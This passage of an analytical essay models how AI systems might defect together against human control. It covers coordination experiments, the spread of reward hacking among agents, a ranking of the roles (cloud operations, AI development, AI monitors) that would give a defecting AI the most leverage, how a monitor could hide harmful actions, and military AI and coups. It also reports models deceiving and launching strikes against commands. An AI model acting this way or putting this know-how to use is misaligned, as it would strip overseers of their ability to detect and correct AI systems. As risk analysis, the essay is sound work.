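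People coordinate coups fairly often, which also bears on Ngo's remark that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow and nobody expects it. By Singh's count, there was at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000 in 80% of sub-Saharan African countries, 67% of Latin American ones and 50% of Asian ones. But people usually coordinate coups within one army, whose officers know each other, and a worldwide defection would have to spread much further.

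### Coordinating without communication

An officer considering defection has to guess what other officers are thinking, but a copy of an AI model can get a good idea of how other copies are reasoning by examining its own reasoning. If it finds the case for defecting convincing, other copies in the same position probably do too. The copies could therefore defect together without exchanging messages that a monitor could intercept.

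*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested whether language models reason in this way. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperating in the game would correspond to AI systems siding with each other against people. Each of nine models was told how similar its opponent was to itself, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

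When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed its opponent nearly every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always betraying at a score of 0% to always cooperating at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed its opponent even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of games at a score of 80%, then stopped cooperating as the score rose further.

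The models that cooperated mostly did so for selfish reasons. They treated their own choice as evidence of what the other player would choose, a kind of reasoning called superrationality, and rarely mentioned the common good. So copies with competing interests, such as two that manage rival firms, might still act together if each thought it would gain.

The experiment also shows why this might not work on a large scale. Cooperation became much harder with more than two players. In the theory that Kundu and colleagues developed to describe the models' reasoning, each player's shortfall from the best outcome that all could reach by acting alike is at most

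R(1 − b^(n−1))

where R is the difference between the player's best and worst possible payoffs, b is the similarity between players and n is their number. With b at 95%, the shortfall for two players is at most 5% of R. For 100 players, the limit is over 99% of R, so the theory promises almost nothing. Exact copies have b = 1 and escape the problem, but copies with different jobs and instructions are not exact copies in this sense. Models may also misjudge how alike they are. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and models that read each other's reasoning tended to rate themselves as very similar. A system that made this mistake could defect and find itself alone.

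Defectors would also need to act at the same time. People who must each name a number from 1 to 100, and win only if they match, tend to choose 1, 50 or 100. Such obvious choices are called focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on coordination questions previously given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the natural answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family matched each other substantially more often. More reasoning did not help, and one model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option in a shuffled list.

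A war, or an order to shut down every copy of a model, would stand out far more as a time to defect than any option did in these tests. The outside shock Christiano describes could therefore both weaken people and give AI systems a shared moment to act.

### What groups of AI agents do in experiments

A bank run has the same two equilibria, since each depositor is safe staying if the others stay but better off leaving if the others leave. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, all copies of the same model, over twelve rounds. The agents could not communicate and saw only their own position and the bank's public finances from the previous round. The bank could survive if they stayed, and nobody had told them to cause trouble. Across seven models, it still failed in 77% of runs, and with four of the models it failed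 every time.

So copies can set off a cascade that serves none of them, and running on the same model did not lead them to the best outcome for the group. When Fu and colleagues let depositors form binding coalitions, the failure rate fell to 26%. Coalitions worked best when many depositors joined early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. But a revolt should be much harder to start than a bank run, because defecting early from human control is dangerous, while withdrawing early from a bank is safe.

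De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied whether a group stays tipped after the push has ended. They repeatedly picked one agent at random from a group, showed it everyone else's opinion on a two-sided question and asked for its own. The chance that it chose the first side closely followed

P(m) = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

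where m is the size of the majority, from −1 to 1, β is how strongly the agents follow the majority, and h is their own bias. When β is large and h is small, the group can get stuck on the side it would not have chosen from an even start. On a question about sex and gender, 35 stubborn agents turned a group of 50 around, and the group stayed there after the 35 had left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's position only while they were present. A strong enough preference can evidently withstand a lot of pressure. These agents were only stating opinions, though, and had nothing to lose by changing them.

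In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied violations of explicit rules in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Its instructions forbade writing code to get around the test and told it to report a task it couldn't complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents using this model worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted by the automatic check then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

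Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, which gives a rough picture of the agents' thresholds.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In Granovetter's terms, about 9% of the GPT-4.1 agents were instigators and most of the others had a threshold of one. Luna's 44% is so high because the instructions in this experiment said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and many agents apparently took that as permission to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

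Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later, but to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. None cheated when the agents moved on to a second problem.

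This is good evidence that contact between agents can spread misbehaviour that most of them would not have shown alone, but much weaker evidence about takeover. An agent that cheated ran no risk and needed no allies, so it did not have to predict what the others would do, as a defector would. It may have just copied code that worked. Every task was also a programming problem with one bad test, and cheating on one is very different from deciding to disobey an army.

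The equilibrium in which people keep control depends on AI systems stepping in when others misbehave. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents can become worse at this when they work in a team. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a manager and eight coders built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos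 Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, and when they noticed harm they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results of the news task less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to give the whole team a written safety specification.

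None of these agents had a hidden aim or tried to gain power, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI systems would defect. But it suggests that a loyal system might see another one defecting and do nothing, because the matter was outside its job. Agents that keep so strictly to their assigned tasks would presumably also be bad at conspiring.

### The balance-of-power objection

Many people doubt that AI systems would act together, because different companies and governments own them. Each owner wants its systems to catch the others' when they misbehave. The systems may also have different aims, and one that does well under human rule might do badly under the rule of another AI. A conspiracy would succeed only if no system that could gain by exposing it did so, and people could increase that gain by rewarding informers, which would raise W in the formula above.

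The researcher Eric Drexler gives the most detailed version of this argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts part of an earlier report. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Participation | Some can stay out | Fails unless all join |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
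| Communication | Free | Through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe |
| Knowledge | All know these conditions | Systems lack strategic information |

Drexler argues that developers can arrange the conditions in the right-hand column and often have ordinary reasons to do so. Several different systems propose plans, because competition improves the plans, and others look for faults. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry out the steps, and further systems monitor the work. Drexler stresses elsewhere that this assumes no limit on the systems' intelligence.

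The argument that many AI systems would keep each other in check is most convincing for systems that answer questions, since one honest critic can expose a lie that all the others support. But a takeover doesn't require every system to join. If 20 systems each have an independent 60% chance of joining, the chance that all 20 join is about 1 in 27,000, but the chance that at least ten join is 87%.

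AI systems in delegated roles would also meet many of the conditions in the left-hand column. They make decisions all day, see the results of each other's work and exchange messages constantly, and many run on models from the same few developers. People could choose to set up Drexler's conditions, but a company that buys the best model for every job is not doing so.

Different aims would not necessarily stop AI systems from defecting together, because two systems that want unrelated things might both prefer to get rid of human control and divide up what is left. Only nearly opposite aims would rule out any such deal. But the systems would have to trust each other to keep the deal. In the earlier example, a system that expected the strongest partner to cheat it out of half its share would value success at 7.5 instead of 15, which would raise its cutoff from 25% to 40%.

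In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI. But he argues that if AI systems side with each other, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with people's, regardless of how many companies own the systems.

Karnofsky's reply assumes the coordination that Drexler disputes, and the experiments give each of them some support. In Drexler's favor, cooperation based on similarity got harder as the number of players grew, and one model in Vaid's study reported the fault whatever its teammates had done. In Karnofsky's favor, most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated with an opponent once they believed it was similar enough to them, and most of Vaid's agents went along after a single cheat had been accepted. A balance of power also depends on where the loyal systems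 are. A loyal system that books hospital appointments could report a revolt by the systems that run the power grid, but could not stop it.

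## Which jobs give AI systems the most leverage

Some jobs would give a defecting AI system far more power than others, and defection in the biggest industries would not necessarily hurt people most or be hardest to reverse.

### Five tests

Five tests give a rough measure of a role's leverage.

1. Dependence: how many other services stop or get worse when this work stops?
2. Speed: how soon does losing it do serious harm?
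3. Replacement: how hard would it be for people or other machines to take over the work?
4. Recovery: do people need the holder's cooperation to restore this service or others?
5. Obstruction: can the holder stop people from intervening, for example by locking them out or by keeping them from learning that anything is wrong?

Dependence, speed and replacement measure how much harm a refusal to work would do, while recovery and obstruction measure whether people could do anything about it. An AI system that controlled insulin pumps could kill people within hours, but few other services would fail with it, and patients could go back to injections.

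*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews how advanced AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure. It examines how failures spread from one system to another, who has effective control once something goes wrong, and whether organisations can detect, contain and recover from the failure. It deals mostly with outside attackers, but the same questions apply if the AI system itself is the problem.

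### Why a sector's size is a poor guide

The obvious way to measure a job's importance is by the money involved, and for small disruptions economic theory supports this. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, applies to an efficient economy with perfect competition:

% change in total output = λ × % change in the sector's productivity

Here λ is the sector's sales divided by GDP. Electricity sales are roughly 4% of US GDP, so a 1% fall in that sector's productivity would lower total output by about 0.04%. The theorem holds because, in such an economy, the price of a good equals what one more unit is worth to each buyer, so losing a few units lowers total output by about what they would have sold for.

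Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart's sales, like spending on electricity, are about 4% of US GDP. Hulten's theorem therefore treats the two as equally important, though few people would expect losing them to do equal damage. They show that the theorem is only a first approximation and becomes less accurate as shocks get larger. If an input has few substitutes, each unit lost is worth more than the one before. Its price then rises faster than its quantity falls, so its share of GDP goes up.

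*How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee 2025) reports that oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so a shock of the same size would have done about four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. When Baqaee and Farhi accounted for this rise, their estimate of how much the 1970s oil shocks reduced world output increased from 0.23% to 0.61%.

The simplest version of their model shows how much larger the gap can get. Suppose the economy consists of electricity, with a 4% share, and everything else. If a fraction A of the normal electricity supply remains, total output as a fraction of normal is

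Y = (0.04 × A^((θ−1)/θ) + 0.96)^(θ/(θ−1))

where θ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily people can make do with other things. As θ approaches 1, this becomes Y = A^0.04, and Hulten's approximation is exact for shocks of any size. With θ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.04/A + 0.96). Losing half the electricity then gives 1/1.04, a 3.8% fall in output. The table shows the fall for several values of θ, which are illustrations and not estimates.

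| Supply lost | θ = 5 (easy to replace) | θ = 1 (Hulten) | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.2 (very hard to replace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 11% |
| 90% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 26% | 78% |

In the top row, a good that people could easily replace looks the same as one they could hardly live without. We can therefore learn very little about leverage from years with only small disruptions.

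Baqaee and Farhi also note that firms within a sector mostly substitute for each other, but sectors mostly do not. This makes correlated defection especially harmful. If the AI systems at one power company stop working, other power companies can make up some of the loss, as on the left of the table. Other sectors mostly can't do the same if the systems at every power company stop, which is the case on the right.

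The example assumes that workers cannot move between sectors. If they could move freely, the damage from a moderate shock at θ = 0.2 would exceed what Hulten's theorem predicts by only about a fifth as much. People could therefore avoid most of this extra damage if they had time to reorganise, but in a sudden defection they wouldn't.

The model measures only lost output, so it leaves out recovery and obstruction. If AI systems seized the power grid but kept electricity flowing, the model would count no loss. Sales are also a poor measure of the importance of control software within a sector, because that software costs far less than the power stations and lines it directs.

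### What AI controls in 2026

The best figures on how much autonomy firms give AI agents come from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate UK finance, published a survey on AI in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered in full used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could act within set limits at 46% of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at 2%.

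Few firms let agents trade. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that fewer than one in ten firms in a survey expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself. However, only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and the number of firms doesn't measure how much money their agents move.

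Staff at these firms can overrule an agent, but they may not know when to. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the central bank is looking at ways to halt automated trading, which may give regulators a cruder override. That could work for markets because they can close for a day without much harm, but a kill switch for payments would itself cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

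Electric utilities mostly use AI to help their staff. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, describes a late 2025 meeting of about 70 executives and engineers from US and European utilities, grid operators and technology companies. They mentioned uses such as forecasting, fault detection, inspection and operator support, and agreed that the near-term opportunity was to make engineers and operators faster, not to replace them. US utility leaders on a 2026 panel also stressed human oversight, according to T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*.

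China is cautious too. In Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China’s power grid?*, Gao Hongchao, who works on a national energy project, says that AI mostly assists with dispatch, which means deciding which power stations run. Grid operators put reliability first, and it is legally unclear who is responsible for an AI tool's errors. AI has more direct influence over demand. In Shenzhen, it helped reduce peak load more than 150 times between 2023 and 2025.

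Automation has gone furthest in electricity trading. In Australia's main electricity market, software makes the vast majority of changes to renewable and battery operators' bids, with little or no human intervention, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026). This software follows preset rules and need not involve AI, but its use shows how much companies will delegate when a market settles every five minutes. The regulator holds the companies responsible for every bid and considers it riskier if they cannot check or adjust bids before the software sends them.

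Companies disagree about how much control automated bidding gives to software. Fluence, in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), argues that bidding software only carries out a strategy set by people, and that traders often trigger new bids by changing a setting. Neoen, in a submission of the same title (2026), calls automated bidding critical to its operations. It also warns that the market could suffer if too many operators relied on the same outside software, which is another example of the common-cause problem.

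Cloud companies run the computers that many of these services need. In the UK survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. AI agents write a lot of software, but it is less clear how often they can change live systems without a person's approval. Engineers can usually undo a bad change if they can still log in and have a clean earlier version, but the login system and the earlier version may both depend on the same cloud.

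AI developers also delegate some of their own work to AI. Anthropic built Cowork, a version of its coding tool for people who don't program, in under two weeks by having the original tool write most of the code, according to *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, an introduction to AI risk by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. People at these companies still decide which models to train and release. If an AI system took over those decisions, it could use one update to change how thousands of customers' systems behave, or withhold an update that would fix them.

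Telecommunications companies have long used software to route traffic around faults, and large warehouses use it to assign stock, robots and deliveries. It is unclear how much of this work they now leave to AI agents. Network engineers can override the software, though they often have to reach it through the network they are trying to repair. People can still drive trucks and load shelves, but they would struggle to find anything in a large warehouse without its records.

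In public administration, officials still have legal authority, and some agencies limit AI to supporting work. The Australian Energy Regulator states that its AI tools help with internal productivity and data analysis but do not make decisions or act on its behalf. Most offices could manage for a while without AI. The danger is greater in an emergency, when officials must decide quickly whether to order a shutdown and may rely on AI for information about what is happening.

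AI systems also check the work of other AI systems. These monitors can work well, as the AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments did. They usually raise an alarm or reject a piece of work. A person can overrule either decision, but has nothing to overrule when a monitor fails to raise an alarm. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

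### A ranking

The table ranks these roles by how much leverage AI systems would have if they held the whole job. It shows where further delegation would be most dangerous, not where AI has the most power today. Roles are ranked first by recovery and obstruction, which determine whether people could undo the harm, and the other tests break ties. "High" means more leverage, so a role that is very hard to replace scores high on replacement.

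| Rank | Role | Dependence | Speed | Replacement | Recovery | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud and software operations | High | High | High | High | High |
| 2 | AI developers' research and deployment | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| 3 | AI systems that monitor other AI systems | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 4 | Telecommunications | High | High | Medium | High | Medium |
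| 5 | Electricity | High | High | High | High | Low |
| 6 | Public administration | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 7 | Payments and markets | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 8 | Logistics | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

All of these scores are judgements, and some matter more than others. Cloud and software operations come first under any weighting because they score high on every test, but the monitors' rank depends on the weighting. If all five tests count equally, with three points for "high", two for "medium" and one for "low", the monitors fall to fifth, and AI developers, telecommunications and electricity tie for second.

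Electricity scores "low" on obstruction because repair crews can still drive to a substation and work the switches by hand. But AI systems running a grid could cut power to the buildings where people were organising a response. Raising the score to "medium" for that reason would put electricity above telecommunications. Payments score "medium" because whoever runs them could similarly freeze the accounts of people trying to intervene.

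The scores for telecommunications, logistics and public administration have the weakest support because they are based on how those services work, with little direct evidence about how much of them AI controls.

### Monitoring and recovery

Monitoring gives AI systems leverage because people rely on monitors to decide where to look, even though monitoring would rank near the bottom of jobs by sales. If every monitor stopped working, no factory would produce less, and some might produce more because monitoring would no longer delay their work.

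Suppose that AI systems take a million actions a day at a large company, that 50 of them are harmful, and that staff have time to check 1,000. A good monitor can include all 50 in the 1,000 it flags for staff to check. If it deliberately leaves them out, the staff will find none. If the staff suspect the monitor and check 1,000 actions at random instead, they will find one harmful action every 20 days on average. Fewer problems would be reported, so the company would look healthier than before.

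A monitor that didn't report misbehavior would also make other misaligned systems more willing to join a takeover, because fewer of them would expect people to catch them early. But a monitor's leverage depends almost entirely on other systems defecting too, because a monitor that defects alone has nothing to hide and gains almost nothing.

Recovery roles can be just as easy to overlook. Suppose a blackout does 10 units of damage a day and crews normally restore power in two days, for a total of 20. An AI system that assigns crews and spare parts could raise the total to 200 by stretching the repair to 20 days, without controlling any power stations. The total would probably be even higher, because the daily damage would grow as people ran out of water and medicine.

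Utilities may soon automate more of their repair work. Li reports in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* that State Grid, the state-owned grid company, plans to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026, partly for emergency response and for work on live power lines. The report relies on unnamed sources, and State Grid could still keep its human crews after buying the robots. But it would be a mistake to let the same AI systems run both the grid and the robots that repair it.

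The most important services also need each other to restart. Power companies need telecommunications to coordinate repairs, telephone networks need power, and both need working software. An AI system that ran one of these services could therefore delay recovery in the others, even if the systems there had only malfunctioned.

### The objection that AI only gives advice

The evidence from finance and electricity largely supports the objection that AI holds few of these jobs in 2026 and that most of it gives advice, which people can ignore. If AI stopped advising traders at Goldman Sachs or dispatchers in China, they could carry on, perhaps with worse forecasts. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also considers the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions limited.

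The authority to reject advice is little use to someone who can't tell that the advice is bad. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator who has full authority throughout and uses an AI assistant to help diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. The operator, short of time and flooded with alarms, accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same false information. A misaligned assistant could give such advice without any attacker.

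An AI system's leverage depends partly on whether people can get the same facts another way in time to act on them. A trader can look at market prices, but grid planners may find it harder. Idaho National Laboratory's *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* warns that the growing use of AI could "condition humans to not understand the system" on which the AI depends.

Bypassing a failed AI system is also easier for one firm than for all firms at once. A bank whose AI supplier fails can hire contractors or switch to a rival supplier, but there won't be enough contractors if every bank needs them in the same week, and the rival's AI may have the same flaw.

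The objection may also become less true. In an S&P Global survey of energy and utility companies, about a quarter of the AI projects funded over the previous year aimed at full autonomy, without human intervention. Those are targets, and many of the projects may not involve running a grid. For now, the objection is convincing for trading and grid dispatch. It is weaker for software, where AI already does much of the work, and weakest for monitoring, because when a monitor reports nothing, people have no advice to reject.

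## Armed forces and police that depend on AI

The ranking of jobs leaves out soldiers and police. A country could keep its electricity running for weeks with every soldier in barracks. But if AI systems seized the power grid and locked out its operators, the country might have to retake it by force, and it could do that only if enough soldiers or police were still able and willing to go.

### People who can refuse

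No ruler can use much force alone. An order to clear a city square passes through generals, police chiefs and sergeants to the people who have to carry it out, and any of them can refuse, stall or fail to turn up. These people, the human enforcement backstop, limit what a government can do to the public. A government would also send them to shut down AI systems that had stopped obeying it.

On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Thousands of police, soldiers and members of a workers' militia stood ready, and many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing that June. Some of the militia had refused to report for duty. The crowd was much bigger than officials had expected, so Helmut Hackenberg, who was in charge of the local party, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz,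 a senior member of the leadership, did not call back in time, and Hackenberg let the marchers pass.

In Leipzig, the government held back even though its forces did not mutiny, because officials doubted that force would work and nobody wanted to be responsible for ordering it. A few refusals do not always stop a crackdown. In Beijing, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, and the government found other commanders who would.

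Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns succeeded much more often when soldiers or police stopped obeying orders, and large nonviolent campaigns were more likely to bring this about. It is hard to tell how much this disobedience contributed to success, because soldiers, like the Ghanaian officers whom Singh interviewed, also desert governments they expect to fall.

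Whether soldiers will suppress protests also depends on who they are. In 2011, Egypt's army, which drew conscripts from the whole country, declined to fire on the crowds in Cairo. Bahrain's government had recruited its forces largely from the Sunni minority and from abroad, and they put down protests by a mostly Shia public. Rulers have long sought soldiers with few ties to the public, and AI gives them a new way to get such forces.

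### How automation removes the check

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people's interests partly because they cannot manage without people. Soldiers and police may overthrow a government that badly mistreats them or the communities they come from, or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as a whole organisation. A government with automated forces would have much less reason to fear being overthrown or disobeyed. It could also use AI surveillance to break up a protest before it grew so large that an official had to decide whether to use force against it, as Helmut Hackenberg did in Leipzig in 1989.

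States could come to depend on AI forces without any conspiracy among AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate because their rivals do, because it saves money, and because AI systems do not take bribes or build up a following of their own. They say this last advantage depends on people succeeding in controlling the AI. If a ruler replaces soldiers who might refuse an atrocious order with misaligned AI systems, the new force might refuse any order.

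When a use of force requires more people, there are more chances for someone to refuse an illegal order. In Ukraine, a strike by one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Suppose a strike needs five people, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing a plainly illegal order. All five will obey about 33% of the time. If obedient software replaces four of them, the order is carried out 80% of the time, and if it replaces all five, the order is always carried out. Real soldiers watch each other before deciding, which makes it more likely that they all obey and also more likely that they all refuse.

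Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what a person could do with forces that never refuse. It concerns AI that obeys a few people, and it assumes AI well beyond what existed when they wrote it. They describe four routes to a coup using military AI:

- A head of state or general gives the order to systems that are openly loyal to that person.
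- An AI developer builds in a secret loyalty, which shows itself only after the armed forces have deployed the systems.
- Someone with far better hacking abilities than everyone else takes over many military systems at once.
- Someone uses AI to design and manufacture a private army before anyone notices.

Secret loyalty is the closest match to correlated defection, since a misaligned aim is much like a secret loyalty without a master. In both cases the system has to pass the military's tests while hiding what it would do later. Forethought worries that one generation of AI systems could build a secret loyalty into the next, and a misaligned system that helps design its successors might likewise give them its own aims. The misaligned system is harder to catch, however, because nobody planted its aim on purpose, so auditors who search the training code for tampering will find none.

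The danger of relying on one AI developer also applies to armed forces. Forethought points out that if one developer's AI designs most military systems, those systems may all share the same weaknesses. A hacker could exploit those weaknesses, but a shared flaw in the systems' aims could lead them to defect together without any hacking.

AI systems openly loyal to one leader are dangerous because they obey too much, so remedies for that danger may not work against defection. Forethought recommends dividing control among many officers, so that nobody commands enough AI systems to stage a coup. That would not help if the systems ignored every officer, unless the officers' systems also came from different developers. Forethought also wants military AI to refuse illegal orders. But a general whose drones refused to advance would then have to work out whether the order was illegal or the drones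 had defected. Training that makes coups harder could therefore let defecting systems pass off disobedience as lawful refusal.

One danger can also follow the other. Forethought notes that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only seemed loyal, and later lose power to them. By then, the new ruler might have dismissed the human soldiers who could have stopped the systems.

### Four failures and how much delegation they need

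Suppose the AI systems in a data centre defect, and the government needs to send a company of soldiers to switch it off. Other AI systems could stop this in four ways. They could hide the defection from the government. They could report it but falsely claim that foreign saboteurs are attacking the data centre and advise that the soldiers defend it. They could fail to pass on the order or to move the vehicles. Or they could attack the soldiers.

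| Failure | What people must have delegated | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information | Sorting and summarising reports | Ask other units, or look at the original reports |
| Distorting advice | Analysis that commanders lack the time or knowledge to check | Consult people or an AI system from another developer |
| Ignoring orders | A link that every order must pass through, or the machines that carry orders out | Send the order by another route to human soldiers |
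| Using force | Many weapons that can find and attack targets without an operator | Fight with whatever forces remain |

Withholding and distorting need the least delegation because they work through people. Even if every soldier is armed and loyal, the human enforcement backstop can still do the wrong thing. Forethought describes a group of officers who hack an AI adviser that most of a country's military uses. The adviser then tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. By Singh's account of coups, that message might help the plotters more than several battalions would. A misaligned adviser could send it without being hacked, perhaps on behalf of a human leader, whom soldiers would accept more easily than an AI system.

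Ignoring an order is much harder to hide. A commander would notice within minutes that nothing had moved, and could telephone the soldiers or send a messenger. AI would have to control either every means of reaching the troops or most of their equipment for every order to fail, as in Christiano's story. AI systems that used force would also have to find their targets, keep fighting after losses and stop people from cutting off their supplies.

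A little evidence suggests that AI models will use force against instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations in which language models acted as military or political decision-makers. Some of the models deceived people without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not prevent this. But these were text exercises in which the models' choices had no consequences, so it is hard to say how they would behave in command of real weapons.

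### What armed forces and police have delegated

US forces used the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff find targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, which gives it a permanent place in military planning and budgets. Fujimoto and Benz describe newer software from contractors that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes every step from finding a target to striking it. AI agents can now also propose targets.

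People still approve the strikes but may have little time to check what they are approving. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting could move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, gives about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots, mostly for office work such as drafting and research. Losing access would be a nuisance but would hardly stop an army from fighting. The system matters more because it lets the same few models influence what very many officers read.

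In Ukraine, software called Delta combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians to show units where everyone is. It also uses AI to analyse video. CSIS estimates that drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine has around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month, which it could not manage without such software. If Delta withheld or altered information, many crews would be working from an incomplete or incorrect map.

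The drones themselves mostly have human pilots. CSIS says every drone, ground robot and uncrewed boat depends on a continuous link to an operator who steers it, finds the target and fires. AI commonly helps with navigation and with recognising targets. CSIS says nobody has fielded full autonomy from start to finish, and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Later in the same paper, however, it says Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Probably such weapons are rare and Russia is trying hard to field more of them.

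Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 25,143 missions by ground robots in August 2026, or about 811 a day. Much of this work is evacuating the wounded and logistics, such as taking supplies to forward positions. One Ukrainian corps plans to replace about a third of its front-line soldiers with robots. People drive nearly all of these machines remotely, so the corps would mostly be moving soldiers out of danger while keeping them in the war, and they could still refuse orders.

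The link to the driver is also the robot's main weakness, because an enemy can jam it. Armies therefore have a strong reason to build machines that can finish a mission after losing contact. But a machine that can keep going without the link may also keep going when its own commander tries to recall it. Designers could make it stop whenever it loses contact, but then an enemy could stop it by jamming the link. The threat of jamming is probably the hardest pressure toward autonomy to resist during a war.

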